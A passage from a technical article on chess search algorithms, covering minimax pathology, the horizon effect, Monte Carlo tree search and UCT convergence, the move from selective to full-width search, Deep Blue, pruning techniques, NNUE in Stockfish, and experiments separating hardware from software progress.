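| Plies searched | Error in judging a position | Chance of finding the only winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 90.0% |
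| 1 | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 81.0% |

The evaluation function classifies 59.4 per cent of positions as won, slightly fewer than the true 61.8 per cent. Each ply of minimax reverses this discrepancy and makes it about 1.24 times as large. After about twenty plies, the program rates almost every position the same, and the rating depends only on whether the depth is odd or even. But a search that reaches the end of the game doesn't use the evaluation function and makes no errors. In this model, extra computation does harm until there is enough to solve the game.

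### Why deeper search works in chess

Chess programs generally play better when they search deeper, and researchers have measured the gain many times. Nau (1983) therefore asked why chess and checkers don't show the pathology. One possible reason was that the analysis predicting the pathology assumed neighbouring positions have independent values. In a real game a single move usually leaves most of the board unchanged, so a player who is winning after one move would often be winning after many of the alternatives too.

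Suppose that in the model half of all positions are won and both moves from a position always lead to the same result, but errors in the estimates remain independent. A two-ply search then makes four independent estimates of the same result. If the current position is lost, the program errs with probability 1 − (1 − 0.1²)², or about 2 per cent. If it is won, the program errs with probability (1 − 0.9²)², or about 3.6 per cent. The average error falls from 10 per cent to 2.8. The choice of move would make no difference in such a game, so chess must lie somewhere between the two extremes. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) recounts earlier work in which correlation between sibling positions was enough to remove the pathology.

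The assumption of a constant 10 per cent error is also unrealistic. Chess programs give positions graded scores, and an error of one pawn can change the apparent winner when the true score is 0.3 but not when it is 5. In *Is real-valued minimax pathological?*, Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2006) used real numbers for both the true values and the estimates, and their model was not pathological. Their earlier paper, *Why Minimax Works* (2005), explains that deeper searches reach more positions where a mistake about the winner is unlikely. They found that this alone removes the pathology, even if neighbouring positions are independent. In *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model*, Luštrek (2004) compared a similar model with chess and judged it not unrealistic.

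Chess games can also end early, so a program that searches another ply may find a checkmate, whose value it doesn't have to estimate. Abramson's *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013, the date on the online copy) reports a 1980s experiment that ran one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised wins at various levels.

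These explanations are compatible, and each describes a way chess differs from the original model. They still allow for pathology in some chess positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found pathology most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and evaluations with few distinct values. Nau's group did not find it widespread in real games, but certain parts of chess could exhibit it.

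### The horizon effect

Even where deeper search helps on average, stopping at a fixed depth causes blunders because the program can't distinguish preventing a loss from postponing it beyond that depth. Hans Berliner, a chess programmer and world correspondence champion, named this the *horizon effect* in the 1970s.

Suppose White's bishop has no escape and Black's king needs two moves to capture it. White's program searches four plies and counts only material. If White makes a quiet move, Black's king approaches, White makes another quiet move, and Black takes the bishop on the fourth ply, for a score of −3. If White instead pushes a pawn to attack a black knight, Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White then makes a quiet move, and Black's king approaches on the fourth ply. The search stops there with the bishop still on the board, for a score of −1.

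The program therefore gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is in the same danger, so the program may give up another pawn, but it will still lose the bishop. A six-ply search would show that the first sacrifice is useless, but two such sacrifices in a row would push the loss beyond the new horizon.

*Quiescence search* deals with the simplest cases. When the normal search ends, the program continues with captures, and sometimes checks and promotions, before it applies the evaluation function. The player to move may decline to capture and accept the current score, since no rule forces a bad exchange. In Shannon's example of a queen exchange, the extra search finds the recapture. The search stays small because most positions offer few captures, and a chess game can contain at most 30.

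Quiescence search does not save the bishop in the example. When the normal search stops, White is to move and has no useful capture, so White accepts the score of −1. That score does not account for Black's threat, which takes another turn to carry out. Programs reduce such errors by searching some forcing lines more deeply than others.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

All these methods fix in advance roughly how far to look. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds its tree one node at a time and lets earlier results decide where to look next. Each round has four steps:

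1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree it has already built until it reaches a position with an untried move.
2. Expansion: it adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the result from there. Early programs played random moves to the end of the game, while later ones often use an evaluation function or a neural network.
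4. Backup: it adds the result to the running average of every position along the path and increases their visit counts by one.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the best average or, in many versions, the most visits.

The usual rule for selection comes from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays among them. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem. Their algorithm, *UCT* (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), selects the move from s to s′ that maximises

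Q(s′) + c·√(ln n(s) / n(s′)).

Q(s′) is the average result so far for the player choosing the move, n counts visits, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with few visits. For example, suppose that a position has 100 visits and three moves:

| Move | Visits | Average result | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 0.2 |
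|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.54 |

With c = 1 the program tries C again, because ten visits say little about it. With c = 0.2 it returns to A.

The program backs up averages, whereas minimax takes the best or worst result. The two agree only if the visits concentrate on the best replies. Suppose Black has two replies to White's move, one that leaves White with 0.9 and another that leaves White with 0.1. Black would choose the second, so the move's minimax value is 0.1. The average is 0.5 if both replies get the same number of visits, and it falls to 0.14 once 95 per cent of the visits go to the second.

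### Does it converge?

Kocsis and Szepesvári stated that the chance of UCT choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of rounds, n, grows, and that the error in its estimated value shrinks in proportion to ln(n)/n. Their theorem concerns a single decision-maker facing chance events over a limited number of steps. For two-player games, they reversed the sign of the values at the opponent's turns and tested the algorithm on artificial trees in which each move adds a random number to a total and the final total determines the winner. UCT reached the correct move after about as many leaves as alpha-beta, both in trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20 and in trees with eight moves per position and a depth of 8. It was sometimes faster when a small error rate was acceptable.

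Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that one step of the proof assumes a kind of independence that does not hold, because each node's results depend on earlier choices below it. The proof also requires large deviations from the average to be exponentially rare, a condition that is unlikely to hold even in an ordinary bandit problem. They replaced the logarithmic term with one proportional to n(s)^¼ / n(s′)^½ and proved convergence for that version, again for a single decision-maker. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites a 2025 extension of their result to problems where chance affects an action's outcome.

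For a finite game with exact results at the end, a simpler argument shows that the original UCT eventually converges to the minimax value, though it gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. The logarithm grows without limit, so UCT keeps revisiting every move. Near the end of the game, the average for each move settles at its true value. Visits to a worse move then grow only as fast as ln n(s), a vanishing share of the total, so the position's average approaches the value of its best move. The same argument applies one ply higher, and so on up to the root.

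### How long convergence can take

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, designed a tree in which convergence takes extraordinarily long. A player moves along a chain of steps and can leave it at any point. If the chain has 20 steps, leaving at once gives a reward of 0.95, leaving one step later gives 0.90, and the reward keeps falling by 0.05 per step until it reaches 0 for leaving at the last step. Going to the end gives 1. The best line therefore looks worse at every step until it succeeds, somewhat like a long series of sacrifices in chess that ends in checkmate.

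UCT spends most of its rounds on the early exits because their averages are higher, so fewer visits continue along the chain at each step. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to AlphaGo's selection rule, which also uses a neural network to suggest moves. Under that rule, to visit the next position on the chain m times, a program must visit the current one at least (m/(cD))² times, where c is again an exploration constant. Once the counts are large enough, the required number of visits is roughly squared with each step back towards the root.

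Their formula for the minimum number of rounds before AlphaGo's rule first finds the reward of 1 is

2^(2^⌊D − 1 − 2·log₂(cD)⌋).

For D = 20 and c = 2, the exponent in the brackets rounds down to 8, so the program needs at least 2²⁵⁶ rounds, or about 10⁷⁷. The paper's example gives a bound of more than 10²⁰⁰, but that does not follow from the formula. Either number is far too many to run, while exhaustive search of a complete binary tree of the same depth needs to examine only about a million leaves. The original UCT rule does even worse on long chains, because the number of visits needed at one step becomes an exponent in the number needed at the step before it.

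Coquelin and Munos also proposed a safer version that explores much more near the root. It avoids the disastrous waiting time, but it can divide its visits almost equally between moves for an exponentially long time, even when one whole branch is plainly better. It therefore loses much of the selectivity that made UCT attractive.

These bounds prove that convergence in the limit guarantees very little at a practical budget. But they poorly predict how UCT plays an ordinary game, because the example depends on special conditions. Orseau and Munos note that their bounds do not apply to a program that never revisits a finished game in a deterministic tree. Such a program would try each exit once and reach the end of the chain within a few dozen rounds. The bounds also assume that the network rates both moves equally, whereas a good network might favour the right one. Nguyen and Ramanujan add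 that a winning strategy in a two-player game must work against every reply, so it has many winning endings and cannot depend on a single hidden one. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman objected more broadly in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) that worst-case results do not explain why UCT succeeded in Go with a limited number of rounds.

### Shallow traps

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman also describe a more ordinary weakness, which involves *shallow traps*, positions in which a plausible move lets the opponent force a win within a few plies. They report that such traps are unlikely in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in games between grandmasters. They also give evidence that UCT, unlike minimax, fails to identify the traps in chess and devotes much of its search to far deeper lines.

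Averaging helps explain the failure. Suppose a tempting move for White allows 30 replies, one of which forces checkmate while the other 29 leave White with an average result of 0.8. If the replies get equal numbers of visits, the tempting move averages 0.77 and looks better than a safe move worth 0.6. The program will prefer the safe move only after more than a quarter of the visits to the tempting move have gone to the reply that forces checkmate. That may take a long time, because this reply looks harmless until the program has found the moves that follow it. An alpha-beta search deep enough to include the checkmate gives the tempting move its true value immediately.

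This difference between alpha-beta and UCT exists only when the computing budget is finite. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, a later paper by Ramanujan and Selman, reports that attempts to make UCT succeed in games that suit minimax had largely failed. They compared the two methods on Mancala because both play it quite well with little modification. These results concern simple versions of UCT, but later programs that combine tree search with strong neural networks play chess very well.

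The selection rule may also be a poor fit for the task. The bandit formula is meant to keep bad plays rare because a gambler loses money on each one, but a chess program loses only time when it examines a bad move. Domshlak and Feldman concluded in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of Monte Carlo tree search for choosing one move at a time.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT can also get worse with a larger budget, as minimax does in the simple model. They created games with an adjustable *critical rate*, the probability that a move other than a designated best one throws away a win. To compare these games with chess, they estimated the rate in samples of about 20,000 chess positions, using deep Stockfish searches in place of exact values. In 40 to 50 per cent of the positions, more than nine-tenths of the alternatives to the best move changed the apparent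 winner.

They then ran UCT on 500 artificial games for each combination of settings, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 rounds. At a critical rate of 1, where every alternative loses, more search eventually made UCT's decisions worse in every combination they tried. At a rate of 0.9 the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a large exploration constant, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. More search could also make alpha-beta's decisions worse, particularly at rates of 0.7 or more.

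UCT can fail in this way even with a perfect evaluation function. When the critical rate is 1 and each position has two moves, about two-thirds of the deep positions with White to move are won for White, whether White's first move was right or wrong. If UCT explores too evenly, it averages over these positions and can no longer distinguish between the two first moves. The theorem that guarantees this requires an extremely large exploration constant, about 233,000 for a search of 10,000 nodes, but the experiments produced the same decline with much smaller constants. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not establish whether this decline occurs in real games. They recommend measuring how UCT's decisions change as the budget grows before using it.

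## When did brute force beat selective search in chess, and when did it lose?

In 1950, long before Monte Carlo tree search existed, Shannon described two ways to limit a chess program's search. A *type A* program examines every move to a fixed depth, an approach programmers later called *full-width* search or *brute force*. A *type B* program examines only selected moves and follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, until the position is quiet.

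Shannon favoured type B. He estimated that a type A program looking three moves ahead for each side would have to evaluate about 10⁹ positions. Even at a microsecond per position, which he considered very optimistic, it would need more than 16 minutes per move. It would also play weakly, because three moves is not very far and the search might stop in the middle of an exchange. By contrast, a chess master in one of the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's think-aloud experiments considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

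Shannon's type B program follows each line for at least two moves, then continues until no piece is under serious attack, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves. To choose which moves to explore, it scores every legal move by how much it deserves attention, giving high scores to checks, captures and attacks. The score needed to pass rises with depth, so the tree gets narrower. Shannon warned that this screening must not remove moves that merely look bad. For example, a move that lets the opponent take a piece is often very strong, because the opponent loses by taking it.

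Early programmers had little choice but to search selectively, because their machines were too slow for full-width search. *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence* describes Bernstein's program of 1957 as the first significant one. It ran on an IBM 704, which performed about 42,000 operations per second, and it used eight questions about the position to pick seven moves for further analysis. With 30 legal moves in each position, a four-ply tree has 810,000 leaves, but if the program considers seven moves in each position, the tree has 2,401. As a rough estimate, if each leaf takes 1,000 operations, the 704 would need more than five hours to search the full tree and about a minute to search the narrow one.

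Alpha-beta greatly reduces this advantage. With ideal move ordering, it examines 1,799 leaves of the full four-ply tree and 97 of the narrow one. Selecting seven moves therefore cuts the number of leaves by a factor of about 19, roughly the square root of the 337 without alpha-beta. The risk of discarding the best move stays the same. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, type B remained more popular until the 1970s, when type A programs had enough processing power and efficient enough algorithms to become stronger.

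### The switch to full-width search in 1973

The most influential switch was in Chess, a program by Larry Atkin and David Slate at Northwestern University. It was a type B program up to version 3.6, and it won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972, without losing a game, according to the organisers' news release, *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (ACM, 1973).

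Slate and Atkin still thought Chess 3.6 was a poor player. In a 1977 chapter quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* page, they compared it to a dinosaur and rated it at about the level of a weak club player. The program used one crude evaluation function both to score positions at the end of the search and to choose the best-looking moves earlier in the tree. If the function underrated a good move, the program discarded the move before a deeper search could correct the mistake.

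The risk of discarding a necessary move also grows with depth. Suppose a selection rule keeps the right move 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. A six-ply line in which every move matters will survive about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). A full-width search misjudges moves too, but it doesn't exclude any within its depth.

When Slate and Atkin rewrote the program in 1973, following a suggestion by Peter Frey, they, in their words, "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The new series, Chess 4.x, ordered its moves by searching repeatedly to increasing depths. It also kept a *transposition table*, a store of positions already examined, so it didn't have to search a position again when it reached it by a different order of moves.

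Chess 4.0 won the 1973 championship within a few months of the rewrite, with little testing. It lost to CHAOS at the first world championship in 1974, but its successors won the North American title four more times and the world title in 1977. These results do not isolate the effect of full-width search, because the old program had also won its tournaments and the rewrite also changed the evaluation function and most of the code. Slate and Atkin attributed the switch to dissatisfaction with their selection rule, not to the arrival of a faster computer. Better alpha-beta techniques and adequate hardware made full-width search practical.

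### What another ply was worth

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories took brute force further with Belle, a machine with special circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions. The Chessprogramming wiki lists its speed as 200 positions per second as software alone and about 160,000 in the version they presented in 1981. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, this 800-fold increase allows a search almost four plies deeper in the same time. Belle won the world computer championship in 1980, and according to Regan, it and Cray Blitz were the first programs to earn provisional ratings above 2200.

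Thompson measured the value of searching deeper by playing copies of Belle against each other in twenty-game matches, with one copy searching exactly one ply deeper. Belle at three plies scored 4 points against Belle at four, and Belle at four scored 5½ against Belle at five. By the Elo formula, the deeper search had advantages of about 241 and 168 Elo points in these matches. The matches continued up to seven plies against eight. Condon and Thompson then ran a larger experiment in which every version from four to nine plies played twenty games against every other.

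Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected the results of these and later experiments:

| Program | Depths compared, in plies | Average gain per ply, in Elo points | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | 3 to 8 | 246 | 20 |
| Belle, 1983 | 4 to 9 | 217 | 20 |
| HiTech, 1990 | 4 to 9 | 195 | 16 |
| LoTech, 1990 | 4 to 9 | 232 | 16 |
| The Turk, 1997 | 3 to 9 | 200 | 80 |

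When each extra ply takes six times the work, a gain of 217 points per ply equals about 84 points for each doubling of speed. This large, regular gain gave programmers a strong reason to build faster machines.

The evidence that Belle's gains shrank as it searched deeper is weaker than later accounts suggest. The 1982 experiment showed no decline at any depth. Regan describes diminishing returns beyond depth 7 in the follow-up, while Heinz sees only a slight hint of them from depth 6 onwards and notes that it is not statistically significant. Twenty games are far too few to settle this. Heinz's formula gives a 95 per cent range of about 20 to 430 Elo points for the match between four and five plies.

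Heinz estimated that detecting a decline in the benefit of deeper search would take at least 1,000 games per match, and then ran an experiment of that size. Copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, played each other in 17,150 games at depths from 5 to 12 plies, with at least 1,050 games in each match. As the depths increased, the deeper-searching copy won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. The results established diminishing returns for Fritz 6 with 95 per cent confidence. These depths are nominal limits, since Fritz 6 could search some lines further and others less.

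Researchers disagreed about whether deeper search alone could beat the world champion. LoTech, a version of Hans Berliner's HiTech with much of its chess knowledge removed, seemed to gain more from each extra ply than HiTech did. That fits the idea that search partly makes up for missing knowledge, but the matches had only 16 games each. Berliner and his colleagues concluded that small increases in depth could not overcome a large gap in knowledge, and that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The developers of Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, projected that a program whose basic search reached 14 or 15 plies, with some lines extended beyond 30, would have a rating of 3400. Regan places Deep Blue's strength between these two forecasts, though its basic search never reached 14 plies.

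### Deep Blue was not purely brute force

Deep Blue combined 480 chess chips with a 30-processor IBM computer. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who designed the machine, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. One processor searched the top of the tree, the other 29 searched the next few plies, and the chips searched the last four or five plies and any captures that followed. The whole machine averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the 1997 match with Kasparov.

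This was only about an eighth of the chips' combined capacity. Alpha-beta is hard to divide among many processors because the result of one branch determines how much of the next can be skipped. A processor that starts on the next branch early may do unnecessary work, and one that waits is idle.

In three minutes, Deep Blue examined every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies. Campbell and colleagues called this full-width search "insurance" against simple errors. They considered null-move pruning, a riskier way to save work, but thought the early research on it didn't provide enough evidence to justify building it into the hardware.

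They also made the search highly selective by extending some lines far beyond the basic depth. An earlier loss to Mike Valvo in a correspondence game had persuaded them that a strong human could calculate important lines deeper than any uniform search. Extending every forcing move would have made the search endless, so they used a system of credits:

1. When one move is clearly better than the alternatives, or answers a serious threat, the side that plays it earns a fraction of a ply in credit.
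2. The program keeps separate credits for White and Black along each line.
3. When one side's credit exceeds 2, the program extends the line by the excess, rounded up to a whole ply. A credit of 2.5 buys one extra ply and 3.25 buys two.
4. Both sides then give up that amount of credit, though neither goes below zero.

A single forced reply has little effect, but a series of them can extend the search much further. On a smaller version of the machine, a nominal 12-ply search followed some lines to an estimated 40 plies. The extensions reduced the full-width depth by about two plies, which the designers considered worthwhile.

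Special hardware also let programs use more chess knowledge without slowing the search. In ordinary software, a more detailed evaluation function takes longer to run and leaves less time for searching. Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the time for an evaluation didn't depend on how many of them the designers used. But nobody could add a new kind of pattern once the chips had been manufactured.

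An earlier version of Deep Blue, searching 50 to 100 million positions per second, had lost to Kasparov by 4 points to 2 in 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of chips, but considered the search good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function. The improved machine won the rematch by 3½ to 2½. Hardware was essential to that victory, but the two matches do not show how much of the improvement came from speed. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), by the chip's designer, describes speed as secondary, though still important.

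### How selectivity returned

Deep Blue used selection mainly to search some lines more deeply. Later programs also used it to search most lines less deeply, but they did not permanently exclude lines as type B programs had. Regan credits two techniques with much of the software progress.

*Null-move pruning* tests whether a player is doing so well that even passing would be good enough. Passing is illegal in chess, but the program can imagine it. Suppose that White is to move, is a rook ahead, and already has a score well above beta, the upper bound in alpha-beta. The program proceeds as follows:

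1. It lets White pass, so that Black moves twice in a row.
2. It searches Black's replies to a reduced depth, for example two plies less than normal.
3. If White's score is still at least beta, it assumes that a real move would do at least as well and skips the rest of the position.
4. If the score falls below beta, it searches White's real moves in the normal way.

If each ply multiplies the work by six, searching two plies less means the test takes 1/36 of the work of a normal search of one move. The total saving is larger because the program often doesn't have to search any of White's actual moves.

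The technique fails in *zugzwang*, where a player would be better off passing. Suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on d7, and Black has only a king on d8. If it is White's turn, the position is a draw, because White must either abandon the pawn or leave Black without a legal move. If it is Black's turn, the king must move away, and the pawn soon becomes a queen. A program that lets Black pass here will find the draw and may wrongly evaluate the position as safe for Black. Regan notes that such positions occur mostly in endings, where programs can detect the risk and switch the technique off. Even when an error does occur, minimax often prevents it from affecting the choice of move.

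A null-move search can also be wrong without zugzwang, because the reduced-depth test may miss a threat that takes longer to carry out.

*Late-move reductions* rely on good move ordering. The program ranks the moves using its previous, shallower search, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. If one of the later moves beats the best move so far, the program searches it again to full depth. Suppose a position has 30 moves, the program searches the last 26 three plies less deeply, and each ply multiplies the work by six. The 26 reduced searches together then take about an eighth as much work as searching one move to full depth.

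A strong move may look bad until the search goes deep enough, so a selective program can miss it. Regan gives the example of a program that searches late moves to half the normal depth. If one of them forces checkmate in n plies, the program may not find the mate until its nominal depth reaches 2n. It repeats the search at increasing depths, so it eventually finds the mate if it has enough time. But a type B program with a fixed selection rule might never search a move it had rejected.

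More computing power also makes late-move reductions less dangerous. Searching a move three plies less deeply leaves only one ply of a four-ply search, but 17 plies of a 20-ply search. The reductions therefore probably suit a fast machine much better than they would have suited Bernstein's.

According to Regan, reductions can lower the effective number of moves searched per ply from about six, with alpha-beta alone, to below two. A billion positions are enough for about 12 plies at six moves per ply, but about 30 at two. The 30-ply search has gaps that the 12-ply search does not, so depth alone does not show which is stronger. However, the success of programs that use reductions indicates that the deeper lines prevent more mistakes than the gaps cause.

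In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 points to 2 on a computer with one dual-core processor. A Medley of Potpourri (2022), a blog, puts Deep Fritz's speed at 8 million positions per second, about a sixteenth of Deep Blue's, and its average middlegame depth at 17 to 18 plies. If both programs took three minutes per move, the number of positions searched grew on average about sevenfold with each ply of basic depth for Deep Blue, and a little more than threefold for Deep Fritz. The comparison is rough because Deep Blue spent part of its effort on extensions and Deep Fritz did not search every line to its nominal depth. It still suggests that better selection was the main reason a much slower machine could play at world championship level.

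### A neural network fast enough for alpha-beta

The next major change was in evaluation. In 2018 Yu Nasu introduced *NNUE*, an efficiently updatable neural network, for the Japanese game shogi. Stockfish, the leading chess program, adopted the method in 2020. Earlier programs scored positions with formulas like Shannon's, but with many more terms. NNUE instead learns its weights from a huge set of positions already scored by another program. This training happens before the game, so it is not part of the budget for choosing a move.

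Large neural networks are too slow for a search that examines millions of positions per second. NNUE saves time because a chess move changes only a small part of the board. In its original form, each input represents the king on a certain square together with another piece on a certain square. There are about 41,000 possible inputs for each side's king, but no more than 30 are active in any position. Each active input adds its own list of numbers to a running total. Suppose that each list has 256 numbers:

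- Calculating the total from the beginning with 30 active inputs requires 30 × 256, or 7,680, additions.
- When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for its old square and adds the list for its new one, which requires only 512 operations.
- When the program takes the move back during the search, it can restore the old total.
- When a king moves, all the inputs that depend on its square change, so the program has to do more work.

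The network's remaining layers are small enough to recalculate for each position. NNUE therefore suits alpha-beta, which constantly makes and takes back single moves. Leela Chess Zero uses much larger networks, which give more detailed evaluations but lose most of this speed.

At first, Stockfish used the NNUE network alongside its handwritten formula. Stockfish 16.1 removed the formula and added a second, smaller network to evaluate easily decided positions quickly, because a precise estimate is rarely worth the extra time when, for example, one side is a queen ahead.

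Two major releases in 2026 changed the network again. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. One move can create or remove several threats, so these inputs require more updating than piece positions alone. The release also extended *correction history*, which adjusts evaluations during a game. For example, if deeper searches repeatedly score a pattern below the network's estimate, the program lowers its estimate for similar positions. According to its announcement, Stockfish 19 has a network with fewer redundant threat inputs and new inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers also removed the small second network, because Stockfish became stronger in positions where that network had performed poorly.

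| | Stockfish 18 | Stockfish 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | SFNNv10 | SFNNv16 |
| Stated gain over the previous version | Up to 46 Elo points | Up to 44 Elo points |
| Game pairs won for each one lost | 4 | More than 3 |
| Positions used in training | Over 100 billion | Hundreds of billions |

In a game pair, the programs play two games from the same opening, each taking White once. A 46-point advantage means an expected score of about 57 per cent, so most of these gains are small compared with the early gains from searching another ply. They are also the developers' best figures, and their sum would not be a reliable estimate of the improvement from version 17 to 19.

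On the fastest available hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second, only about four times Deep Blue's average speed, though programs count positions differently. Even at the 84 Elo points per doubling implied by the second Belle experiment, a fourfold increase would add less than 170 points, and the diminishing returns that Heinz measured suggest a smaller gain at these depths. But the Stockfish developers say their program is stronger than any human even on old or low-end machines, which Deep Blue's successors could not achieve through raw speed. Better pruning and evaluation must account for most of the progress since 1997.

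Faster hardware contributed to those rules indirectly. Stockfish's developers use volunteers' computers to play test games between slightly different versions of the program, and they keep changes that improve the results. They also needed a lot of computation to score and learn from hundreds of billions of positions. A programmer in 1973 might have thought of a late-move reduction, but could not have played the thousands of games needed to find out exactly how large it should be.

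## How much of chess software's progress was adaptation to faster machines?

Late-move reductions do little harm in a 20-ply search but would badly weaken a four-ply one. Other parts of a modern chess program may also suit the fast machines its developers test it on. When a new program beats an old one, some of its advantage may come from rules that would have helped with any amount of computing power, and some from rules that help only with a lot of it.

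Programmers had tried to divide the credit for chess engines' progress between hardware and software before 2021. VandeWettering (2014) discusses a 2010 attempt by Bob Hyatt of Cray Blitz in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) divided the progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Christiano, an AI researcher, wanted to know how quickly software improves when people invest in it. He proposed a way to separate the three parts and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment.

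One change in Stockfish 17 is a clear example of adaptation. It affects how the program uses memory on computers with several processors, typically with more than 100 cores in total. The developers measured speedups of up to 2.8 times on such machines and expected no benefit on ordinary home computers.

### Two matches

Christiano's experiment needs an old program and a new one, each near the best of its time, and a typical computer from each period. It has two parts:

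1. Shrinking: run the old program on the old computer, and cut the new program's budget until the two are equally strong.
2. Enlarging: run the new program on the new computer, and raise the old program's budget until the two are equally strong.

Each match gives a ratio between the two budgets. The shrinking match measures how much software has improved at the level of play the old program was tuned for. The enlarging match measures that improvement plus any adaptation to large budgets. If the new software were ten times as efficient at every budget, both ratios would be ten.

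The two invented methods from the discussion of crossovers show how the ratios can differ. Suppose the old program is rated 1000 + 200·log₁₀(C) and runs on a machine that examines 10⁷ nodes per move, while the new one is rated 400 + 300·log₁₀(C) and runs on a machine that examines 10⁹. The old program is rated 2400 on its own machine. The new program needs about 4.6 million nodes to reach 2400, so the shrinking match gives an efficiency ratio of 2.2 at the old level of play. On its own machine the new program is rated 3100, and the old one would need about 32 billion nodes to match it, so the ratio at the new level of play is 32.

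Christiano also asked for several controls. Programs limited to the old machine's computing power should also be limited to its memory. The experimenter should exclude opening books, tablebases and learned rules that took more computation to produce than the old programmers had available, or at least measure their influence. The experimenter should also check the result with games against a third program. For the shrinking match, the new side should use whichever modern program plays best on a tiny computer, even if a different one is best on a large computer. Few people still work on programs for tiny computers, so this match may understate the progress that was possible.

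### Stockfish 8 on a computer from 1994

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had already tried something close to the shrinking match. Hippke used Stockfish 8, which has a handwritten evaluation function, and simulated slower computers by limiting the number of nodes it could examine. Stockfish played about 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and against older programs, which calibrated the ratings. Hippke then used published benchmarks to match each node limit to processors and approximate years.

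Stockfish 8 still played at Kasparov's rating of 2850 when limited to about the speed of a 100 MHz 486 processor, which Intel introduced in 1994. So a desktop computer with the right software could have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue beat him. Stockfish searches about 6,200 positions per second on a Pentium 75, another processor of that period, according to a benchmark that Hippke collected later. Deep Blue searched about 20,000 times as many positions per second on average.

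Hippke calls this situation a *hardware overhang*: existing hardware could support much better performance than current software gets from it. Hippke estimates the overhang for chess at two to three orders of magnitude in computation, or slightly more than ten years. The advantage of modern software shrank on the still slower 386 computers, as one would expect if some of its improvements help only in deeper searches.

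The experiment kept memory constant, although a real 486 would have had much less. Hippke thought the estimates of computing speed might be off by about 20 per cent, and certainly by less than 50, which matters little for a result that is a factor of hundreds. Matches between copies of one program may exaggerate the rating lost with each cut in computing power. If they did here, Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on an even slower machine.

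Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, whose large neural network makes each evaluation slow. Leela reached a rating of about 3000 at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with about half as much computation. In a later discussion, Hippke reported that Leela gained slightly more than traditional programs from extra computation and lost more when computation was scarce. A crossover would produce this pattern, but the rating curves are rough, and an old machine might not have had enough memory to run the network.

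Christiano later used Hippke's results to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. He concluded that Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation Fritz used. He preferred Stockfish 8 to newer versions because it has no neural network, so the comparison leaves out computation used for training.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

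In July 2021 Hippke ran both of Christiano's matches on a smaller scale, using two versions of Stockfish released about eight years apart. Between 2013 and 2021, good processors for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast, rising from 10 million to 78 million positions per second. In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much thinking time to equal Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. When the newer engine was limited instead, Stockfish 13 searching 375,000 positions per move equalled Stockfish 3 searching 10 million. Hippke described this as a factor of 30, but the ratio is closer to 27, and the result is based on only ten games.

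The two ratios are so close that they show no sign of adaptation. But the versions belong to the same project, and their developers worked with machines that differed in speed by a factor of only about eight. The games were also very fast, and Hippke assumed, without testing, that slower games would give the same result.

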